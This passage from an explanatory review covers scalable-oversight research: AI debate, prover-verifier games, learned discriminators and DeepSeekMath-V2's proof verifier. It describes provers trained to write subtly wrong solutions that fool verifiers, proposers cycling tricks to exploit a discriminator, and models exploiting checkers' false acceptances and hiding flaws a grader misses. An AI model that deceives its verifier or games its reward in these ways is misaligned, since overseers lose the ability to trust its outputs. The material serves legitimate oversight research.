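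Michael, Khan and their colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that chooses which answer to defend. The model chose the correct answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions and 84% of the other written ones, so a judge who simply agreed was usually right. In this setting, judges were at least as accurate overall with a consultant as with debate. But when the model chose the wrong answer, judges caught the error far more often with debate. That ability is more valuable in training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

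### Training debaters on pairs of speeches

Radhakrishnan had not found that better debaters made the judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues reported such an effect the following year. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on 1,611 transcripts from the experiments by Michael, Khan and their colleagues. It learned to predict human judges' verdicts and confidence levels, not the correct answers, and about 10% of those verdicts were wrong. Leaving aside the stated confidence, the loss was:

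judge's loss = −ln(probability given to the human judge's verdict)

This loss depended on the correct answer only through people who were trying to pick it. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were right. Fine-tuning made it more accurate and much better calibrated, so the verdicts it gave with 75% confidence were right about 75% of the time.

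Arnesen and colleagues then froze the judge and trained the debaters, which were copies of the much smaller Llama 3 8B. They used a version of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a labeller has marked one as better. It makes the better response more probable relative to the other, without letting the model drift far from the version it started from. For a response y, let Δ(y) be the logarithm of the model's current probability of writing y divided by the starting version's probability. The model's implied preference for response y₀ over y₁ is:

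Q = σ(β(Δ(y₀) − Δ(y₁)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly training penalises drift. If y₀ is the better response, standard DPO minimises −ln Q. This loss doesn't depend on how much better y₀ is.

A judge that reports probabilities also shows how much better. If its confidence in the debater's side is C₀ with one speech and C₁ with the other, the target preference P and the debater's loss are:

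P = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁))

debater's loss = −P ln Q − (1 − P) ln(1 − Q)

Arnesen and colleagues set γ to 7, so confidences of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of 0.80, while 0.72 and 0.70 give a target of 0.53. Standard DPO would treat both pairs as equally decisive. The loss also includes a small term that favours the better speech. Without that term, the loss is lowest when Q equals the target P. For the first pair, with β at 0.5, the odds of writing the better speech rather than the worse one are then about 16 times their starting value.

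Each debate had two turns, so the value of an opening speech depended on the speeches that followed. To estimate that value, one debater wrote two openings, then two second speeches for each opening, and the judge scored the four resulting debates. Suppose the judge's confidence in that debater's side was 0.9 and 0.7 after one opening, and 0.7 and 0.5 after the other. The openings then score 0.8 and 0.6, the averages of their two debates, and each second speech gets the score of its own debate. This gives three pairs to train on, one of openings and two of second speeches. Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, and the training data covered both answers to every question. Training therefore rewarded a speech for the wrong answer whenever it persuaded the judge.

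The researchers also tried rewarding debaters with the logarithm of the judge's confidence and with the log odds that Radhakrishnan used. Both versions beat standard DPO but won only about four in ten debates against a model trained with the confidence itself as the reward.

### An accuracy gain with little refutation

The test covered 433 QuALITY questions. During training, the debaters' win rate against other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Better debaters helped the judge even on questions where the debate model preferred the wrong answer. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, convincing the judge about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

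Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy to find out where debate's advantage came from. The accuracies are averages over all stages of training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, each written without sight of the other | 75% |
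| Debate | Both cases together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate appear before either side can answer the other. The judge was also just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech, without replies. Khan and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues in 2024, had likewise found no benefit from extra rounds. Either the debaters refuted each other badly or the judge made little use of their refutations. In both cases, the gain mostly shows that a judge does better after reading the evidence for both answers, and it does little to support Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

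An opponent may still matter during training. When each model gives one speech, debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge and differ only in how the models were trained. Yet in the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with the models trained to debate. In the two-turn version, training nearly doubled how much text debaters quoted from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' success also carried over to an unmodified GPT-4o judge that they had not trained against. Their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. Repetition and unsupported claims are probably less persuasive when the judge can compare them with a better-supported case.

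### New debaters and new questions

Training the debaters while the judge stays the same widens the ability gap between debaters and judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how such a gap affects oversight, using existing models of different strengths. They gave each model Elo ratings for debating and for judging, and fitted lines relating these to its general Elo rating. With debaters 400 general points ahead of the judge, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7%, close to guessing between two answers, even allowing for intermediate models that oversee one another in a chain. The estimate falls further for stronger systems.

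In the main debate experiment, the debaters' rating hardly changed with general ability, presumably because a stronger liar also faced a stronger opponent. The judge's rating rose with general ability, so the judge was the limiting factor. These figures are extrapolations for judges without special training. Training a judge on debates could make it better than its general ability suggests, but only if what it learns still applies to the debates it is needed for.

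Bowman calls it "a big open question" whether training on subjects where people can check the answers transfers to harder ones. Minimising the log loss makes a judge calibrated on average over its training debates, but not necessarily over others. Suppose that in the labelled debates, the side with the longer quotations is right 80% of the time. A judge that has learned only this will give that side a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.50. On a new subject, or once debaters have learned to quote at length for either answer, that side may be right only half of the time. The judge still reports 0.8, so debaters keep earning more for longer quotations, while the judge's average loss rises to 0.92, compared with 0.69 if it always reported 0.5.

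A judge could instead learn habits that work on any subject, such as checking whether a quotation supports the claim beside it. Some results suggest this. Arnesen and colleagues never trained their judge on transcripts from their own debaters, yet it became more accurate as those debaters improved. Khan and colleagues improved GPT-3.5's judging by fine-tuning it on 569 examples from debates between people, labelled with the correct answers. But both judges were trained and tested on the same kind of reading question. Arnesen and colleagues' judge also faced only a small model that had been trained fairly briefly, so the result is some evidence that a judge can handle new debaters but little evidence that it can handle new subjects.

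Michael and colleagues warn that a judge trained on known answers might predict them from what it already knows instead of relying on the debate. QuALITY's stories are freely available online, so a language model may have read them. Such a judge could look accurate in tests while giving debaters little reason to argue well. Training on human verdicts instead may help, and people can give verdicts even on questions without known answers, but the judge then also learns their mistakes. In the debates between people, human judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

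Even a known answer depends partly on the question writer's judgment. Michael and colleagues told judges to predict which option the question writer had marked as correct, and debaters rated about one in eight of the marked answers as arguable or wrong. Someone who uses debate on an unsettled question has no answer key, so they have to resolve ambiguities according to what they want to know.

Radhakrishnan proposed a direct test of transfer. Researchers would train a judge and debaters on several labelled tasks, freeze the judge, and then train separate debaters on a task the judge had never seen. The researchers would know the answers to the new task but use them only to check the verdicts. If the verdicts became reliable as the new debaters improved, the judge's skill would have carried over to new questions and new debaters.

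Michael and colleagues recommend collecting human verdicts on new subjects and on debates between improved models, and continuing to train the judge on them, rather than relying on transfer alone. Collecting these verdicts is expensive because human judges must not know the answers beforehand, and they become more familiar with a subject with every debate they read. In prover-verifier games, researchers instead retrain the verifier against models that try to deceive it. Many later debate experiments keep a language-model judge frozen.

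More human verdicts won't help if people have blind spots that correction can't remove. A member of Bowman's audience suggested that optimal debaters would learn to hide their mistakes in those blind spots. Bowman expected careful judges to stop falling for a fallacy after being fooled by it several times, but accepted that we shouldn't rely on the method if some weaknesses in human reasoning can't be trained away.

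## Prover-verifier games: the judge as a trained discriminator

Michael and colleagues advised retraining the judge continually as the debaters improve, which normally means paying people for new verdicts. Image generation researchers have already trained a judge continuously against the system it judges, without human labels.

### Labels that come free

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks together. A generator turns random numbers into images. A discriminator looks at an image and estimates the probability D that it came from a collection of real images and not from the generator. Averaged over many images, the losses are:

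discriminator's loss = −ln D(real image) − ln(1 − D(generated image))

generator's loss = ln(1 − D(generated image))

The discriminator's loss is the ordinary log loss for a judge. The correct label, "real" or "generated", is always available because the training program either took the image from the collection or had the generator make it. The generator's loss falls as the discriminator mistakes more of its images for real ones. Early in training this loss is almost flat, because the images are so poor that the discriminator's output D is close to 0. Raising D from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss by only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator on −ln D, which falls by 0.69 for the same improvement and has the same end point.

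For a given generator, the best possible discriminator reports:

D = frequency among real images / (frequency among real images + frequency among generated images)

An image that is three times as common in the real collection as in the generator's output gets a D of 0.75. The generator does best by matching the real frequencies exactly, and D is then 0.5 for every image. This suits image generation, where the only aim is to produce images like those in the collection.

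Now suppose the two sources are proofs by mathematicians and proofs by a model. The same formula applies, and it has no term for validity. Suppose 90% of the mathematicians' proofs end with the customary small square, and 30% of the model's do. A discriminator that uses only this feature gives 0.75 to every proof with a square and 0.125 to every proof without one, valid or not. The model learns to add squares. Once it adds them as often as the mathematicians do, the discriminator has to rely on another difference.

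Validity affects the reward only if the discriminator can detect errors, and the discriminator will tend to learn easier differences first. Even a perfect discriminator would push the model to match rather than beat the mathematicians' error rate. If 5% of their proofs contain a mistake, the discriminator could recognise a model that never made one by its lack of mistakes.

### Training on expert demonstrations

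Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used a discriminator of this kind to train language models to reason. They call it a critic, but it does not argue. In the simplest version of their method, the discriminator reads one answer at a time and receives a reward of 1 for correctly identifying whether an expert or the proposer wrote it. The proposer receives 1 when the discriminator attributes its answer to an expert. Once the proposer's answers are as good as an expert's, the discriminator can only guess, so the proposer's reward is mostly noise.

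Their full method, RARO, shows the discriminator an expert's answer and the proposer's answer to the same question, and lets it declare a tie. The rewards for their mathematics experiments were:

| Discriminator's verdict | Reward to discriminator | Reward to proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the proposer's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The discriminator does best by picking an answer only when it is more than 55% sure, and calling a tie otherwise. The rewards are not constant-sum, because they sum to 1.15 for a tie and 1 for any other verdict. When Cai and colleagues removed the reasoning that the discriminator writes before its verdict, it called every pair a tie. Those verdicts carried no information, and the proposer stopped learning. In the full version, ties levelled off at about 70% of verdicts.

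The RARO paper tests the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24; on DeepMath, a broad set of mathematics problems; and on poetry. For poetry, GPT-5 wrote a short prompt to fit each published poem, the model wrote its own poem from that prompt, and GPT-5 compared the two. The table gives the accuracy on the first two tasks and the share of the model's poems that GPT-5 preferred to the published ones.

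| Task and model size | Before training | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none |

On Countdown, the learned discriminator was nearly as useful as a program that checks the answer. On DeepMath, it closed somewhat more than half of the gap between the untrained model and RLVR.

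The mathematics results are weaker evidence about arguments than they may seem, because the discriminator saw only final answers, not the reasoning behind them. In DeepMath, the expert's answer was the correct answer from the dataset, and in Countdown it was a solution by GPT-5, with unsolved puzzles left out. Whenever the proposer's answer was wrong, the expert's was right, so "by an expert" and "correct" were nearly the same label. RARO did not use a program to compare answers, but its demonstrations still contained the ground truth. A collection of expert essays or research reports would not be guaranteed to be correct.

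Training was less stable on poetry, which is closer to the open-ended tasks Cai and colleagues designed the method for. The rewards to both roles oscillated, although quality rose overall. Cai and colleagues don't determine whether the oscillation reflects several equally good styles or a fault in the training. They also note that the discriminator may prefer very different answers at different stages, and that nobody has extracted a readable list of its criteria.

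The proposer also exploited the discriminator by cycling through a fixed set of tricks, returning to old ones after the discriminator had forgotten them. Irving and colleagues had worried about similar cycles in self-play. Cai and colleagues countered this by drawing half of the discriminator's training pairs from a store of all the proposer's earlier answers. Without the store, the discriminator's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the discriminator ended up calling ties by default. The smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4% without the store, compared with 41.3% for the full method.

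### Why the verifier has to commit first

Prover-verifier games keep the adversarial training but label each example by whether it is correct instead of by where it came from. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced them for yes-or-no questions. The prover, which has the proposer's role, is powerful but untrusted. It sends a message to a verifier that is trustworthy but too limited to answer the question alone. If the verifier then gives "yes" a probability of p, the losses are:

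verifier's loss = −ln p if the answer is yes, −ln(1 − p) if it is no

prover's loss = −ln p in both cases

The prover always argues for "yes", so it helps the verifier when the correct answer is yes and works against it when the correct answer is no. There is no second debater to point out a lie, so the verifier has to rely on its own method of checking messages. Anil and colleagues want that method to be complete, meaning that some prover can convince the verifier of every true "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one.

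Whether training can be expected to lead there depends on which player commits to a strategy first. A small example, adapted from one that Anil and colleagues analyse, shows why. The answer is yes half of the time. When it is yes, the prover can send a special token that it can't send otherwise, much like a valid proof, which exists only for a true claim. It can also send a blank message at any time. The verifier sees only the message, and for simplicity its probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99. The prover's average losses are:

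| | Prover sends the token whenever it can | Prover always sends a blank |
|---|---|---|
| Prover commits first, and the verifier adapts | 2.31 | 0.69 |
| Verifier has already committed to believing only the token | 2.31 | 4.61 |

In the first row, if the prover uses the token honestly, the verifier learns that a blank means no. The prover then loses heavily on half of the questions, and the logarithm makes those losses larger than the gains on the other half. If the prover always sends a blank, the verifier can only report 0.5, and the prover's loss is 0.69. The prover therefore does better by sending messages that carry no useful information. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of producing so much noise that nobody can tell what is true.

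In the second row the verifier does not adapt, so a blank never convinces it. The prover's best reply is to send the token whenever it has one, and the verifier then answers every question correctly. Anil and colleagues prove more generally that if the verifier commits to its method first and sees the question only afterwards, the game is at equilibrium exactly when that method is complete and sound. This leader-follower equilibrium is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, and prover-estimator debate also relies on one.

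The timing of the question matters because a verifier that saw it before choosing a strategy could choose "always say yes" when the answer is yes, and be right without checking anything. Simultaneous choice is also a weakness because it allows an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores every message, as well as one in which it uses a sound method. In either case, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

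In practice, Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn, which looks for an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and then tested whether they had found a sound one. High training accuracy is not enough to show this, because the verifier may have learned a "tell", an irrelevant feature of the messages that correlates with the answer. They therefore froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or searched directly for the most persuasive message.

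In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a plus sign hidden in a small image was blue. It could look at only part of the image and relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After adversarial training, it accepted all the true claims, and at most 1% of the claims it accepted were false. A verifier whose prover always tried to help during training accepted every false claim in the same tests. The difference is clear, but the images and the checking method were very simple.

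### Rounds of training on school mathematics

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the idea to written solutions. They used GSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with numerical answers, and added 100,000 generated problems. A program compared each solution's final answer with the known one. The prover and verifier were both models from the GPT-4 family, and in the main runs the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

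A single model played two provers, with a prompt assigning the role at random. The helpful prover had to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. The deceptive prover, which the paper calls "sneaky", had to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. Its prompt asked for a subtle flaw and presented this as a study aid. Each round then went as follows:

1. The researchers collected solutions from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
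2. They trained a new verifier on these solutions to score the correct ones higher.
3. They trained a new prover, in both roles, against that verifier by reinforcement learning.
4. They added its solutions to the collection and began the next round.

They reset both models at the start of every round, so only the collection changed between rounds. Like the store of old answers in RARO, the collection is meant to keep the verifier from forgetting earlier deceptions, which might happen if it saw only the latest ones. The prover and the verifier trained on separate halves of the problems.

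The verifier gives each solution a score V, which can be any number. For a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, its loss is:

verifier's loss = −ln σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect))

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.13 if the correct solution scores 2 points higher. A small extra term keeps the scores centred on zero.

For the prover, Kirchner and colleagues subtracted the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem, written in the same role. A solution below the average earned −1. For one above it, say by 0.8, the reward depended on the role:

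| | Helpful prover | Deceptive prover |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.8 above average | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect, 0.8 above average | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Below average, correct or not | −1 | −1 |

The correct answers are used in both the verifier's loss and the prover's reward. Kirchner and colleagues prove a result like that of Anil and colleagues, in which the verifier commits first and anticipates the prover's best reply. Their training departs from this theory because the verifier, though it still goes first in each round, has learned only from replies to earlier verifiers.

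They also tried a reward that seems more natural, in which a solution earned its score V if its correctness matched the prover's role and a fixed penalty of −2 otherwise. Training went worse, which they attribute to the discriminator's weakness. Nearly all the helpful solutions were correct and nearly all the deceptive ones incorrect, so a verifier could do well by recognising the two roles' styles without checking any mathematics. To test how easy this was, they trained a very small discriminator to tell the two roles' solutions apart. Under the fixed-penalty reward, it could do so easily throughout training. Under the reward in the table, it could do so easily in the first round, but by the last round it did about as well as guessing.

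### What the verifier and the readers could check

The deceptive solutions became harder to spot over the rounds. An early one contains several obvious mistakes, such as 3 × 60 = 150. A later one contains only one mistake, in a problem about two flatmates buying paint for 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet a gallon. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and the remaining steps follow correctly from that, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three.

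The verifiers improved too. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with new provers trained only to deceive, using three different rewards, and counted the training steps until an attack succeeded. The number of steps generally rose from round to round. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Verifiers a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round.

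When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced rambling solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a deceptive prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

The paper mainly studies legibility, meaning how easily a reader can check a solution. The first prover, trained on correctness alone, became very accurate, but its solutions grew long, worked through each problem in several ways, and ended up largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged these less accurately and more slowly than the original model's solutions, especially on problems the prover could not solve reliably.

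The contractors checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they could check them as well as they could check the original model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems than that model. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only on correctness, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suspect they overestimated this loss because the prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. A second model could instead rewrite a correct but unreadable solution for human readers.

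The result for the helpful prover is fairly solid. It rests on 15,983 judgements by 75 contractors, who saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and were not told whether they had judged correctly. However, the test excluded the easiest and hardest problems, those for which a prover's 128 attempts were all correct or all incorrect. These made up about a third of the problems in each round.

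Evidence on the deceptive prover is weaker. People caught fewer of its errors in later rounds, but this result comes from a ten-contractor pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend. The pilot also included a prover with no assigned role, rewarded only for the verifier's score. Retraining against it made the verifiers somewhat more robust, but people did not become significantly better at checking its solutions. This is weak evidence that the roles help with legibility.

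Kirchner and colleagues point out that their setup resembles consultancy more than debate, because the verifier never receives two opposing solutions together. The contest between honesty and deception takes place during the verifier's training, while a user of the finished system sees one helpful solution and one score.

### Longer exchanges

In both experiments the prover sends one message and the verifier cannot reply. Computer scientists have long known that asking questions can help a weak verifier. In a textbook example, a prover claims that two networks of points and lines differ by more than the names of their points. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, randomly renames its points, and asks the prover which one it picked. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same. Its chance of guessing right 20 times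 in a row is less than one in a million.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) study how neural networks can learn exchanges of this kind. Their framework builds on the game by Anil and colleagues, includes earlier designs as special cases, and allows more than one prover, which brings it close to debate. They add new protocols, compare them with existing ones in theory, and test them on a toy version of the network problem and on checking code with language models. Kirchner and colleagues expect that letting the verifier ask questions would reduce the number of examples it needs.

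### What retraining protects against

A frozen judge keeps the same errors however often a debater exploits them. When the verifier is retrained, a deceptive solution that fooled it in one round becomes an example of an incorrect solution in the next, and the same trick then earns less reward. The deceptive prover is useful because it searches for such errors before they affect the model that people will use. Retraining can only repair errors that some prover has found, though, and Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible deception. An error too hard for any available prover to find might do little harm until a stronger prover is available.

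The repair depends on knowing that the convincing solution was wrong. The prover's role doesn't establish this, even though the role is already known and the deceptive prover is meant to be wrong. Like the image discriminator's label, the role records only the source. A verifier trained on it would learn to recognise the deceptive prover's habits, and it would be misled whenever that prover was right or the helpful one made a mistake. The experiments could distinguish role from correctness only because a program checked every answer.

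Kirchner and colleagues accept that their method is less relevant where ground-truth labels are too hard or expensive to collect. They suggest training on many subjects with known answers, in the hope that legibility carries over to others, or using signals such as whether a model's answers agree with one another. They tested neither idea, and all their results come from one set of fairly easy problems.

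Even these labels covered only the final number, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct for both the verifier and the helpful prover. In school mathematics, faulty reasoning rarely keeps producing right answers. But a written proof often has no final number to check, so training a grader for full proofs requires labels for the argument itself.

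## DeepSeekMath-V2: a trained grader for written proofs

Written proofs are probably the most favourable case for a learned judge, because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a step valid, and everything needed to check the argument should be on the page. The difficulty is scoring each attempt without paying an expert to read it.

Rewarding the final answer avoids that cost, but many proofs have no final answer, and faulty reasoning can reach a correct one. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two sets of problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. One set needed only short answers, and the other needed full proofs, which experts graded. GPT-5 got 65.6% of the short answers right but earned only 20.0% of the points on the harder half of the proof problems. For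 DeepSeek R1, the figures were 60.8% and 3.8%. The two sets contain different problems, so difficulty may explain part of the gap, but a model can clearly get most short answers right and still write poor proofs.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers are also poor graders, often accepting proofs with obvious errors. The team at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier to grade the argument itself, then used its grades to train a proposer.

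### The verifier's labels and reward

The team collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them, revising each over several rounds because its first attempts were terse and full of errors. Mathematical experts then graded a random sample:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
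- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap

Citing a published result does not excuse a proposer from proving it. The verifier sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution, because an unsolved problem would not have one. It writes an analysis of the proof's flaws and then gives a grade s′. If the expert's grade is s, the reward is:

verifier's reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

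The format term is 1 if the analysis and the grade follow the required layout, and 0 otherwise. The examples below assume it is 1.

This reward scores a single grade, whereas the log loss scores a probability. The reward also encourages hedging. Suppose the verifier assigns a 45% chance to each of the grades 0 and 1, and a 10% chance to 0.5. Answering 0.5 earns 0.55 on average and either extreme earns 0.50, so the verifier does best by giving the grade to which it assigns the lowest probability. This is a small defect with only three grades, but it means that a 0.5 can reflect the verifier's uncertainty about the proof as well as a minor flaw in it.

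### Checking the flaws that the verifier reports

A proof that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every odd n might rewrite the expression as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) and observe that one of three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3. It might then claim that (n − 1) × (n + 1) is divisible by 8 because both factors are even, but that guarantees only a factor of 4. The claim is true because one of any two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4, but the proof omits this step. An expert using DeepSeek's scale would presumably give the proof 0.5.

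A verifier could also give the proof 0.5 while ignoring the gap and objecting to the factorisation, which is correct. Its grade would match the expert's, so it would earn the full reward despite inventing a flaw. Shao and colleagues wanted to prevent this because a proposer can't improve a proof by trying to fix invented flaws.

They had experts grade the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a second model to predict those grades. They call this model the meta-verifier. Its grade is 0 if every reported flaw is spurious and 0.5 if only some are. An analysis also gets 0.5 if it contains misstatements or if its grade doesn't fit the flaws it lists. Otherwise it gets 1. The verifier's reward became:

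verifier's reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's grade

Four possible analyses of the divisibility proof would then earn:

| Verifier's analysis | Grade given | Match with the expert | Meta-verifier's grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the gap | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the gap but also objects to the factorisation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Objects only to the factorisation | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
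| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The meta-verifier gives full marks in the last row because Shao and colleagues instruct it to accept any analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Missing those errors is penalised only through comparison with the expert's grade. This is sensible while an expert's grade is available.

After this change, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned these quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it, so some improvement was to be expected. New expert grades of the analyses would be stronger evidence that more of the reported flaws were real.

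### The proposer's reward

The simplest reward for the proposer, which the paper calls the generator, is the verifier's grade for its proof. Shao and colleagues wanted the proposer to check its own work as well. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore required a self-assessment in the same form as the verifier's analysis and made it part of the reward:

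proposer's reward = format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m)

Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the grade the proposer gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment. The expert no longer appears in the formula, so truth affects the proposer only through what the verifier and meta-verifier learned earlier.

If the proposer submits the divisibility proof, its reward depends on whether it admits the gap and whether the verifier notices it:

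| Proposer's self-assessment | Verifier finds the gap (s = 0.5) | Verifier misses the gap (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "No flaws", grade 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Admits the gap, grade 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

In the top left cell, for example, the proof earns 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38. The self-assessment earns 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12, because its grade is half a point too high and the meta-verifier accepts an analysis that lists no flaws. When the verifier finds the gap, admitting it raises the reward by 0.12, and repairing it would raise the reward to 1. When the verifier misses the gap, admitting it lowers the reward by 0.12. The proposer's prompt warns, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", but the proposer is instead penalized for admitting flaws that the verifier can't detect.

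### Replacing the human graders

The team alternated between training the verifier and training the proposer. Each proposer started as a copy of the latest verifier, and from the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined both skills. As the proposer improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. At first the team gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses as hints. It then automated the labelling of new proofs:

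1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a flaw several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade are valid, that grade becomes the label. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the label is 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

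In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks, but give no figure.

The method relies on repeated analysis, which can catch flaws the verifier sometimes notices but usually misses those it almost never notices. Suppose each analysis has a 10% chance of noticing a certain flaw, independently of the others. The chance that 64 analyses all miss it is then about 0.1%. Checking whether a reported flaw is real is easier than finding one, so a verifier that usually misses the flaw can still produce good labels. But if each analysis has only a 0.1% chance of noticing the flaw, all 64 miss it about 94% of the time. The flawed proof then gets a label of 1, and the next verifier is rewarded for accepting proofs like it.

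### Results in competitions

For the competition results, the final model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then revised the 64 best proofs using selected analyses. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. Experts graded the best proof for each problem.

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
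| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

The first two are gold-medal results. The proofs of the fully solved problems had all passed every analysis, and on the other problems, the model had usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. Human experts graded the proofs, so this is good evidence that a learned grader can guide a model to correct proofs at this level. Shao and colleagues also report that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems without any search. That result is weaker evidence, because their own verifier graded the comparison and only their model had been trained to satisfy it.

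The competition results don't show which parts of the reward were necessary. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) used DeepSeek's reward design but dropped the self-assessment, so the proposer's reward depended only on the grade for its proof. Their system scored 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026, one more than the gold-medal threshold. A proposer can evidently reach that level without the self-assessment term, but the two systems differ in too many ways to measure what the term contributes.

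### What an opponent would add

In DeepSeekMath-V2, the verifier raises objections, as a critic would in a debate, and the meta-verifier rejects the spurious ones. The meta-verifier thus does part of what a rebuttal would do, and may do it better than a proposer, which would have an incentive to dispute valid objections too.

But the meta-verifier can only reject false criticisms of a proof. It never points out errors that the verifier missed, and no other model is rewarded for finding them. The verifier's reward depends on matching the label. If the divisibility proof is wrongly labeled 1, a verifier that reports the gap and scores the proof 0.5 earns 0.5, while one that misses the gap and scores it 1 earns 1. The proposer's self-assessment has the same weakness, because the proposer earns the most when it agrees with the verifier.

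No model is trained to look for the verifier's mistakes either, as Kirchner and colleagues' deceptive prover was. The proposer can still come across them, because any proof the verifier accepts earns the reward and no rival model points out its errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect checkers, reports that models exploit a checker's systematic false acceptances once their own attempts start to trigger them.

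A critic rewarded for every confirmed flaw would have an incentive to keep searching after the verifier had stopped. The meta-verifier could act as judge, since it already decides whether alleged flaws are real. Researchers have since trained critics in debates on competition mathematics. However, a critic copied from the same model might miss the same flaws as the proposer, so a critic would help most with flaws that the model can find but has no incentive to look for.

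### How well models grade proofs

Independent tests suggest that grading single proofs is still hard for general-purpose models. Luong and colleagues published IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written proofs with human grades. Models had to sort the proofs into four categories (correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect) without seeing a reference solution. The categories were about equally common, so guessing would be right roughly 25% of the time. The best of five models, OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time.

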